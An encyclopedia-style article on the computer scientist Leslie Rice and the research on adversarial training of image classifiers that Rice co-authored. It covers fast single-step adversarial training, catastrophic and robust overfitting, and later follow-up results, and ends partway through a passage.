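# Leslie Rice: research on adversarial robustness at Carnegie Mellon

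## Leslie Rice's education, career and field of research

Leslie Rice is a computer scientist whose published research deals mainly with adversarial robustness, which is how well neural networks perform on inputs deliberately altered to make them fail. Rice received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, working with the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter. Rice's best-known work is two papers written with Kolter and Eric Wong, who was then one of Kolter's doctoral students. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a training method most researchers had dismissed produced networks about as robust in tests as those trained by the standard method, with much less computation. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that networks trained for robustness get worse if training goes on too long, a problem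 that ordinary networks mostly avoid.

### The University of Texas and fast matrix multiplication

Rice's earliest paper, which is unrelated to attacks on neural networks, dates from November 2016, when Rice was in the Department of Computer Science and the Institute for Computational Engineering and Sciences at the University of Texas at Austin. Rice's co-authors there were Jianyu Huang, Devin Matthews and Robert van de Geijn, and the paper appeared the next year at a conference on parallel computing.

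Their subject was matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the running time of scientific software. Matrices are large grids of numbers. When each matrix is divided into four blocks, the ordinary method multiplies pairs of blocks eight times. Strassen's algorithm needs only seven of these multiplications, but some extra additions. Applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, it reduces the work for two n-by-n matrices from about n³ operations to about n^2.807. In practice, the extra additions and especially the extra data movement between memory and processor offset much of this gain, so for a long time the algorithm was often faster only on very large matrices.

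Huang, Rice and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, sought to reduce the memory traffic. Fast multiplication code already copies blocks into the processor's cache before it multiplies them. The team did the additions during that copying, and added each product directly to the right parts of the answer instead of storing it in a temporary matrix. They also built a generator to write the code. It takes a scheme for dividing the matrices and a table of which blocks to add before each product, and produces a working program and a model of its running time. The generator can also nest different schemes, and the team used it to produce and compare more than 200 implementations.

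The gain depends heavily on the shape of the matrices. On a single processor core, with long thin matrices (14,400 by 480, times 480 by 14,400), the seven-product program ran 11.9% faster than the ordinary method, while an earlier implementation of the same algorithm ran 3.0% slower. One round of the shortcut can give a gain of at most 14.3%. When the researchers raised the inner dimension from 480 to 12,000, making the matrices nearly square, the old and new code both ran 13.1% faster than the ordinary method. A more elaborate scheme, with 40 products in place of 54, ran 34.0% slower than the ordinary method on the thin matrices even in the new code. The new code therefore made some of these algorithms useful in cases where memory traffic had previously made them too slow, but not all of them.

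Only one source links the Leslie Rice of the Texas paper to the one at Carnegie Mellon. CSAuthors, a bibliographic database for computer science, lists the Texas paper, four of the Carnegie Mellon papers and the doctoral thesis under one author on its page *Leslie Rice*. Databases of this kind sometimes merge people with the same name, but the dates fit a single career well enough. ML Anthology, a machine learning bibliography, has a page *Rice, Leslie* that begins in 2020, so it neither supports nor contradicts the link. The public records located do not show which degree, if any, Rice took at Texas.

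### Carnegie Mellon, the thesis and the co-authors

By January 2020 Rice was in Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department, the affiliation listed on both of Rice's 2020 papers and on a third from 2021. Rice's 2023 thesis is titled "Methods for robust training and evaluation of deep neural networks". CSAuthors lists only its title and year, but the thesis probably draws on the three papers, since the two from 2020 are about training and the one from 2021 is about evaluation.

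Kolter is a co-author of all six machine-learning papers that ML Anthology lists for Rice. In L4DC's *Zico Kolter*, a biography for a conference on learning and control, Kolter said much of his group's work aimed to make deep learning safer, more robust and more explainable. The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, where he was then chief scientist of AI research, funded much of that work, according to the same biography. Kolter has since become head of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. He also sits on OpenAI's board, where he chairs the safety and security committee, and co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter*, a profile from a research funder.

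Wong finished a doctorate under Kolter in 2020, spent two years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and has taught at the University of Pennsylvania since 2022. Rice and Wong contributed equally to both 2020 papers, according to notes in the papers and to Wong (2025) in *Curriculum Vitae*, though Wong is listed first on the one about fast training and Rice on the one about overfitting.

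In 2021 Rice published *Robustness between the worst and average case* with Anna Bair of the Machine Learning Department, Huan Zhang of the Computer Science Department, and Kolter. It examines the range between random disturbances and the most harmful one possible. Rice also co-wrote two workshop papers that year. One, with Wan-Yi Lin, Fatemeh Sheikholeslami, Jinghao Shi and Kolter, concerns provable protection against adversarial patches, attacks that can alter one region of an image in any way. The other, with Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh (the first author), Lin, Zhang, Kolter, Leonid Boytsov and Filipe Condessa, concerns making existing classifiers more robust.

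Rice's last listed paper, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at a conference in 2023. It describes a classifier with provable guarantees, built by combining ready-made image models. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both then at Google, were joint first authors. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, also of Google, was third author and Rice was fourth, followed by Mingjie Sun and Kolter of Carnegie Mellon.

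The thesis is the latest public record found for Rice, and no professional page was found that gives a later position. Gray Swan AI lists *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* among the research on its website, but Kolter co-founded the company, so the listing is not evidence that Rice worked there. No talk, interview or post by Rice about AI safety was found.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

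An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Given an image x with the true label y, and a classifier f that labels it correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) is not y. The change has to be small enough that a person would still give the image the same label, since otherwise the model has made no mistake. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. Carlini and colleagues note that undefended modern classifiers often fall to nearly 0% accuracy under changes too small to notice.

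To measure robustness, researchers must first define a "small" change. They do this with a threat model, the set of changes that the attacker may make, usually written Δ. In Rice's papers, Δ is nearly always the set of all changes up to a size ε, measured by one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

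These two sets differ more than one might expect from the formulas. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. Each number has 256 possible levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ limit for this collection, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker change every number by up to eight levels. Changing them all by eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 limit of 128/255, or about 0.5. The ℓ2 limit would, however, let the attacker change only one number by 128 levels, or every number by a little over two.

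A claim of robustness therefore means little unless the reader knows which norm and ε it assumes, and it doesn't cover changes outside the set they define. Rotating a photograph or adding a sticker in the corner will usually move it far beyond both limits, though neither change would fool a person.

### Adversarial training, FGSM and PGD

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers inside it, to make its loss small. The loss is a score for how wrong the network's answers are on the training images. Adversarial training does the same thing on attacked images, made afresh as training goes along. Both 2020 papers write the goal as one problem nested inside another:

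$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_k \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(f_w(x_k + \delta_k),\, y_k\big)$$

Here w stands for the weights, f_w for the network with those weights, x_k and y_k for the k-th of the n training images and its label, δ_k for the change made to that image, and ℓ for the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each image that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the total loss small despite those changes.

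The inner part is difficult because the loss of a neural network, as a function of δ, has many separate peaks, and for a large network nobody can reliably find the highest in a reasonable time. In practice the trainer runs an attack that finds a harmful change, though perhaps not the most harmful one, and updates the weights on the result. How well this works, and whether it is practical, depends on how good the attack is and how much computation it takes.

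The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, is about as cheap as an attack can be. It starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of numbers showing how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each pixel value went up. FGSM throws away the sizes of those numbers, keeps only their signs, and moves every pixel value by the full allowance:

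$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y))$$

If the gradient is 0.3 at one pixel value and −0.01 at another, the attacker raises the first by ε and lowers the second by ε. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best attack within the ℓ∞ limit, because each change would increase the loss as much as possible. But the loss is not linear, so the direction that looked best at the original image may be a poor one once the attacker has moved the full distance.

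Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking many small steps and looking at the gradient again before each one. Under an ℓ∞ limit it goes like this:

1. Start from a change δ that is zero, or random within the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Bring back whatever has strayed outside the limit: a change above ε becomes ε, and one below −ε becomes −ε. This is the "projection".
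4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, N.

An attacker with enough time runs the whole procedure from several random starting points and keeps the most harmful result, in case one run has stopped at a minor peak in the loss. Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. For ℓ2 limits the outline is the same, but each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change until it fits the limit.

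PGD requires a gradient computation for every step. Wong and colleagues calculate that adversarial training with N steps is typically about N times slower than ordinary training. Researchers accepted the slowdown because FGSM, a faster attack, seemed not to work for training. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on FGSM examples, but in 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues broke the resulting defence by taking several smaller FGSM steps in a row. The next year Aleksander Madry and colleagues used a multi-step attack with random starts during training. Their version, PGD adversarial training, was still effective in 2020, by which time attacks had broken many rival defences.

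### Measuring robustness with strong attacks

Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack, or as robust error, the share it gets wrong. The two add up to 100%, so a robust error of 43% is the same result as a robust accuracy of 57%. Standard accuracy and standard error are the same measures on unaltered images. Both 2020 papers measure robustness with PGD.

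Robust accuracy is measured under a stated attack, so it is an upper bound on the model's true robustness within the threat model. The attack may miss adversarial examples that a better one would find, and a weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is.

Rice and colleagues describe a series of defences that appeared to work when published but later failed against stronger attacks. These included distillation (training one network on the softened outputs of another) and several methods for detecting altered inputs. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that a large group of defences had relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, so gradient-based attacks failed even though the examples still existed. One such defence, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a series of binary values. Because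 these values change in jumps, the encoding has no gradient for FGSM or PGD to follow. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding when computing gradients, and the attack worked again.

For this reason Wong and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models with 50 PGD steps of size 2/255 from each of ten random starts, or 500 gradient computations per image. That much computation would be impractical during training, where every image needs a new attack on every pass through the data, but a test runs only once, on a finished model. Wong later taught in lecture notes at the University of Pennsylvania that evaluation needs a very strong attack, while the attack used in training only has to be strong enough.

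## Fast adversarial training with a single-step attack

Before 2020, training a robust network required enough computing power to run PGD. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training with seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs, two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and colleagues traced the earlier failures of FGSM training to details that are easy to change.

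### "Free" adversarial training and the starting point

The idea came from the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues. To update a network's weights, a computer runs a batch of images forward through the network, then works backward to compute the gradient of the loss. The same backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the images, with almost no extra computation. "Free" training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. It repeats each batch m times in a row so the attack can build up over several steps, and divides the number of epochs (passes through the data) by m to keep the total work constant. The attack on each new batch starts from the changes made to the previous batch's images.

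With m = 8, this took 785 minutes and gave 46.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.53% for the PGD-trained network under the same attack.

Each step in "free" training is a full-sized FGSM step, yet the resulting networks withstood PGD attacks. Wong and colleagues attributed this to the starting point. "Free" training starts each new batch of images with the perturbation left over from the previous batch, and there is little reason to think a perturbation made for other images suits the new ones. They guessed that the benefit came just from starting somewhere other than zero, in which case a random start should work as well.

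### The algorithm, and one pixel worked through

For each batch, the method does the following:

1. Draw a random change δ, with every pixel value's change uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Take one signed step of size α, using the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Clip the result to [−ε, ε], as in PGD.
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

Single-step adversarial training needs two backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, so an epoch takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

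If the step size α is too large, it cancels the effect of the random start. For a pixel with a positive gradient and a limit of ε = 8 levels, a step of α = 10 moves a starting perturbation of −6 to 4, while a start of 3 would reach 13 and is clipped to 8. With α = 16, every start ends at 8, because even −8 + 16 is 8. Plain FGSM, which starts at zero and moves by 8, also ends there.

Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with each variant, and averaged the results over three runs:

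| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from previous batch's change | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", m = 8, same speed-ups | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
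| PGD, seven steps, same speed-ups | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Both variants that always end on the boundary scored zero. The team concluded that training examples must "span the entire threat model", because a network trained only on changes of exactly 8 levels learns to resist those but not smaller ones. When they ran PGD against failed networks, the harmful changes did tend to lie further inside the limit than usual. But the worked example casts some doubt on this explanation. With α = 10 and a positive gradient, the change always ends between 2 and 8, so the most successful setting also leaves out part of the range.

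Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already tried random starts with FGSM in 2017, but they started from the corners of a smaller cube and took half-sized steps. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues found that this older method gave 34.58% robust accuracy with a spread of 36 points between runs, while their own method gave 86.21% with a spread of under one point. Most of the gain came from drawing the starting point uniformly from the whole allowed set.

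They also used MNIST to test whether the networks were truly robust or only resisted PGD. For small enough networks, mixed-integer linear programming can determine exactly which images have an adversarial example within the limit. At ε = 0.1 (pixel values here run from 0 to 1), it verified that 96.8% of images had no adversarial example for the FGSM-trained network, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. At ε = 0.3, the limit used in training, the calculation was too large to finish, and the method could not handle larger networks at all. These results are good evidence that single-step training can produce real robustness, but they don't show much about how robust it makes networks that classify photographs.

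### Where the speed came from

The headline result was a CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Only a small part of the saving came from FGSM.

The original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes on the team's hardware. The team borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. A cyclic learning rate steadily raises the size of the weight updates from zero to a maximum and then lowers it, which lets training finish in far fewer epochs. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the calculation with shorter numbers, which recent graphics processors handle faster. With both techniques, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, about 280 times faster. Replacing PGD with FGSM cut the time to 6.3 minutes, a further 2.8-fold speedup.

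Part of the factor of 280 also comes from using a smaller network than the original code does. Still, the larger lesson for anyone with a modest budget was that a better training schedule can shorten training, since PGD needed 10 epochs where the original had used 205. "Free" training, previously the fast alternative, took 17.4 minutes with the same techniques and no longer had an advantage over PGD.

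On ImageNet, FGSM training was compared only with "free" training. At ε = 2/255, FGSM reached 43.43% robust accuracy in 12.14 hours, and "free" training reached 43.28% in 52.20 hours. "Free" training had higher accuracy on unaltered images, 64.37% against 60.90%, and at ε = 4/255 it was slightly more robust, 31.08% against 30.18%. The 52.20-hour run did not use mixed precision; with it, "free" training takes 38.76 hours, still about three times as long as FGSM.

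### Was it as good as PGD?

Wong and colleagues described their FGSM training as being as effective as PGD training. Their best FGSM result was slightly above the 45.80% that Madry's group had published for PGD in 2017, but 4.6 points below the PGD network in their own table, which reached 50.69% after 68.8 minutes. It would have been fairer to say that FGSM gets most of the robustness in under a fifth of the time.

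Li, Jana and colleagues made this objection within months, in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). In their own runs, PGD with a conventional schedule and early stopping reached 51.74% in 166 minutes, while the fast method reached 46.14% in 12 minutes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0.00% entries in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training goes well for a while, then robust accuracy against PGD drops to about zero within an epoch or two, even on the training images. Accuracy against FGSM rises at the same time, so someone who tracks only that number will think the model has improved.

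Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had become so curved around each image that the gradient no longer pointed towards harmful changes. FGSM then produced easy examples, and training on them did not improve robustness.

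*Fast is better than free* remedied this with early stopping, using a check that takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, the trainer runs a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images. If robust accuracy has suddenly dropped, training stops and the trainer keeps the earlier network. This raised robust accuracy to 38.86% for the zero-start network and 40.38% for the α = 16/255 network. However, standard accuracy fell from about 85% to 71%, probably because training stopped long before the schedule ended.

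### Does a random start prevent the collapse?

Li and colleagues tried the random-start method on a longer schedule of 100 epochs, with 25 random seeds. Every run collapsed before epoch 70. When they checked shorter runs every ten batches instead of every epoch, they found that even a successful run had collapsed briefly and recovered within a few batches. On their account, the random start makes collapse rarer and helps the network recover from it, but doesn't always prevent it.

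To test this, they removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped. The network stayed robust over the long run. Restoring the random start and keeping the occasional PGD batches gave 48.43% robust accuracy in 28 minutes. Using that combination as a warm-up with a smaller ε, then PGD for the last few epochs, gave 53.09% in 41 minutes, which was higher than PGD alone reached and took a quarter of the time.

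Fast adversarial training can also fail when the allowed perturbation size, ε, is too large. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest ε at which FGSM training worked on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. On a dataset of house-number photographs, it was 0% at 8/255.

They also tested the explanation that training perturbations need to span the threat model, and the result contradicted it. They altered PGD training so that every pixel's perturbation ended at exactly +ε or −ε. This should have lowered robust accuracy if variety were essential, but accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

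Their own explanation was that the random start helps by making the change shorter, since the linear approximation behind FGSM gets worse as the Euclidean length of the change grows. At ε = 8 and α = 10, their formula gives a typical change of about 7.1 levels per pixel value, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. At α = 16 it gives exactly 8, which fits the collapse there. So they dropped the random start and took steps of 7/255. With early stopping, this scored 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random-start method.

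A shorter step avoids the collapse only by training against a weaker attacker, so they also proposed a way to keep the loss close to linear. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the limit. It is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the collapse described above it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss, with a weight λ that the trainer chooses:

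$$\lambda \, \big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x \ell(x, y),\, \nabla_x \ell(x + \eta, y))\big)$$

At ε = 16/255, the random-start method scored zero, GradAlign 28.88%, and ten-step PGD 33.24%. GradAlign's penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM, losing much of the time saved by using a single-step attack.

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found something cheaper, and it sits badly with the explanation from length. Their method, N-FGSM, draws the random start from a range twice as wide, [−2ε, 2ε], and doesn't clip afterwards. In the one-pixel example, a start of 12 followed by a step of 8 ends at 20, far outside the limit of 8. These changes are longer on average than those of plain FGSM, yet training didn't collapse on any of the three image collections they used, though a few settings with large ε needed more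 noise or a smaller step. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign at a third of the cost, and it survived long schedules. PGD with ten steps remained more robust, by a margin that grew with ε.

The evidence is weakest on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM without a random start did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and at 4/255 it beat the random-start method, 30.6% to 27.8%. The random start therefore probably contributed little to the ImageNet results in *Fast is better than free*. At 6/255, they saw the random-start method collapse to 0.1% while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. de Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse at the same ε, with 16.49% for the random start and 0.08% without it. ImageNet runs take a lot of compute, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat theirs with other seeds, so chance may explain the disagreement.

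### Causes and remedies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't agree on what causes the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes it to gradients that become concentrated in a few pixel values, and adapts the attack's norm to how concentrated they are. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to react to a planted pattern. These accounts could describe different aspects of the same event, and the loss of a feature during the collapse may be a result of it rather than its cause.

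Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why training doesn't correct catastrophic overfitting once it begins. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved it every 100 batches, along with a running average of its weights. Between two successive saves, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy against PGD stayed at 44% to 46%. Pan then moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Robustness fell by 69% to 77%, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so it gave gradient descent almost no signal to reverse the drift.

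The remedy is to reset the weights to their average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. This works only while the average is still robust, and with plain FGSM the average eventually loses its robustness too. Pan therefore used the resets on a more elaborate single-step method, which had collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. None of four runs with the resets collapsed, though Pan notes that with so few runs the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

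For a comparison on equal terms, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods on the same network for 100 epochs. They tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that usually gives scores a few points lower than PGD. Some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, with the spread over three runs:

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
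| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start (Wong, Rice and Kolter) | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 |
| NuAT, a single-step method with a consistency penalty | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 |

The 2020 method is now well behind, and its large spread suggests that it still collapses in some runs. N-FGSM is nearly five points better in the same time. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but the single-step methods in the benchmark also use weight averaging, so they should be compared with the last row. The best of them come within half a point of it in less than half the time.

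Pan has since reported 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with the resets. On CIFAR-100, the same base method scored 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging, and used about half the computation. The resets were never triggered on CIFAR-100, so that gain came from the base method. At ε = 8/255 and on small images, single-step training thus roughly matches PGD training, as was claimed in 2020, but it needs more than a random start to do so. There is much less evidence for larger ε and for full-sized photographs.

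## Robust overfitting and the case for early stopping

In their second 2020 paper, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter asked how long adversarial training should run. They found that if it runs too long, the network overfits: it learns accidents of the training set along with the general patterns, and its error on new images rises. Classical statistics predicts this for any network large enough to learn its training images perfectly, but in ordinary deep learning test error usually keeps falling, or levels off, even after training error reaches zero. The usual practice there is to train for as long as is practical.

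### The learning curve

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment by Madry's group with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, training a wide residual network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Over the same period, error on unaltered test images improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the overfitting.

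Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on four image collections, under both norms:

| Collection | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

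The figures are robust test errors. "Best" is the lowest error at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs. The perturbation limits are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2, except on ImageNet, where the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255.

The ImageNet rises are the largest in the table but also the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training two robust networks that another group had released. The results were noisy, and error on unaltered images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5% for the ℓ∞ network, so the decline was not limited to robustness. The ℓ2 limit is unclear too. The final version of the paper gives 76/255 in its table and 128/255 in its text, while an appendix to the preprint describes training within a radius of 3. Since 3 equals 765/255, the 76 may be a misprint for 765.

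Robust overfitting is a gradual loss of robustness on new images to the attack used in training, unlike catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden collapse. Both can occur in FGSM training. With a step small enough to avoid the collapse, robust error still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of a 200-epoch run. A 50-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate ended at 53.2%, close to that low. The short schedules in *Fast is better than free* therefore probably avoided robust overfitting by finishing before it began.

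### TRADES and the measurement of progress

The finding mattered most for comparisons between methods. A leading method at the time was TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It replaces the adversarial training loss with two terms:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes the network when an attack changes its output. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The trainer sets β to choose how much accuracy on unaltered images to give up for stability under attack.

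The reported robust error for TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, compared with 54.2% in the original PGD results from Madry's group. The TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, so the apparent gain could not be credited to a better loss function alone. The released code stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, its robust error rose from a best of 44.1% to 50.6%.

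They then evaluated plain PGD training at its best checkpoint too. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Researchers had been comparing the best checkpoints of new methods with the last checkpoint of PGD training, so they had credited the new loss functions with much of the improvement that came from early stopping.

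Rice and colleagues extended this conclusion to almost all recent improvements on PGD training, though TRADES was the only one they reran. Later measurements support a somewhat weaker claim. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a smaller network with PGD and with TRADES, and tested it with AutoAttack. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 46.80% with TRADES and 41.84% with PGD, a gap of 5.0 points. At the best checkpoints, the gap was only 1.3 points, 49.03% to 47.74%. Checkpoint choice explained about three-quarters of the original gap, but the TRADES loss still seemed to help a little.

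Picking a checkpoint by its test error uses the test images to build the model, which can make the result look better than it should. Rice and colleagues checked this by holding out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and choosing the checkpoint on those alone. The chosen checkpoint, from a smaller network than the one in the TRADES comparison, had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 points higher than the 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. They urged other researchers to select models on validation sets and to examine learning curves as well as final scores.

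### What failed to prevent it

The best result came right after a sharp learning-rate cut, so the schedule was an obvious possible cause of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules, including a linear decline and a cosine curve. All of them still led to robust overfitting, and none matched the best checkpoint of the stepwise schedule. Making the stepwise cut slightly deeper lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, but the error rose again afterwards.

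Network size didn't explain robust overfitting either. Rice and colleagues found double descent in adversarially trained networks of different widths, meaning that test error falls as networks grow, rises for a while at intermediate sizes, then falls again. Researchers often use this pattern to explain the absence of overfitting in deep learning. But longer training hurt at every width, even though it also lets a network fit its data more closely. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 improved the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, which still left a gap of seven points between the best and final errors.

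They also tried the standard remedies for overfitting. Penalizing the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the ℓ2 norm of the weights discourages complicated solutions. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last remedy adds 500,000 outside photographs with pseudo-labels, which are labels predicted by an ordinary classifier.

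| Remedy, CIFAR-10 | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Pseudo-labelled photographs | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Penalties strong enough to remove the gap between training and test error also made the network worse overall. Cutout and mixup reduced the late rise in test error, but neither ended with a lower error than early stopping alone, and combining them with early stopping barely helped.

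The ℓ2 row contains another misprint. In the column for the difference between final and best error, the published table repeats the final error, 55.2, where subtraction gives 8.8. The preprint's appendix gives the difference as 8.8 but the final error as 51.4%. The 51.4% may be correct, since Rice and colleagues call ℓ2 the best of the explicit penalties, and a final error of 55.2% would be worse than ℓ1's.

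The exception was extra data, in the form of pseudo-labelled photographs. With these, robust error varied by almost ten points late in training, so the final average was no better than early stopping alone. But keeping the best checkpoint gave a robust error of 40.2%, an improvement of more than six points.

### Why it happens

Rice and colleagues documented robust overfitting without explaining it. Dong and colleagues proposed that the labels cause it. Standard training pushes the network toward full confidence in one class for every image, but some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attacked version may no longer justify that confidence, even if the dataset's label is correct. On this account, the network first learns the easy images and later memorizes the hard ones, and so becomes less robust on new images.

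Two observations support the idea that large changes to an image make its label less suitable. Robust overfitting did not appear when ε was small. And when Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts, largely the same images were hard for both, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come more from the images than from chance in one training run.

Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalizes departures from it. This penalizes the network for becoming confident about a hard image after making low-confidence predictions early in training. Against ten-step PGD, plain training peaked at 52.64% robust accuracy and ended at 44.92%. With temporal ensembling, it peaked at 55.79% and ended at 54.83%. Even the final network beat the early-stopped baseline, so early stopping was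 no longer the best single remedy.

Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, however. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved that robust overfitting can occur with perfect labels. In their simplest case, a linear model has to recover a true direction θ\* from exact data. Let a be the model's error along that direction, and b the length of whatever the model has wrongly learned at right angles to it. The attacker may make only changes that leave the true answer unaltered. The expected squared error under attack is then:

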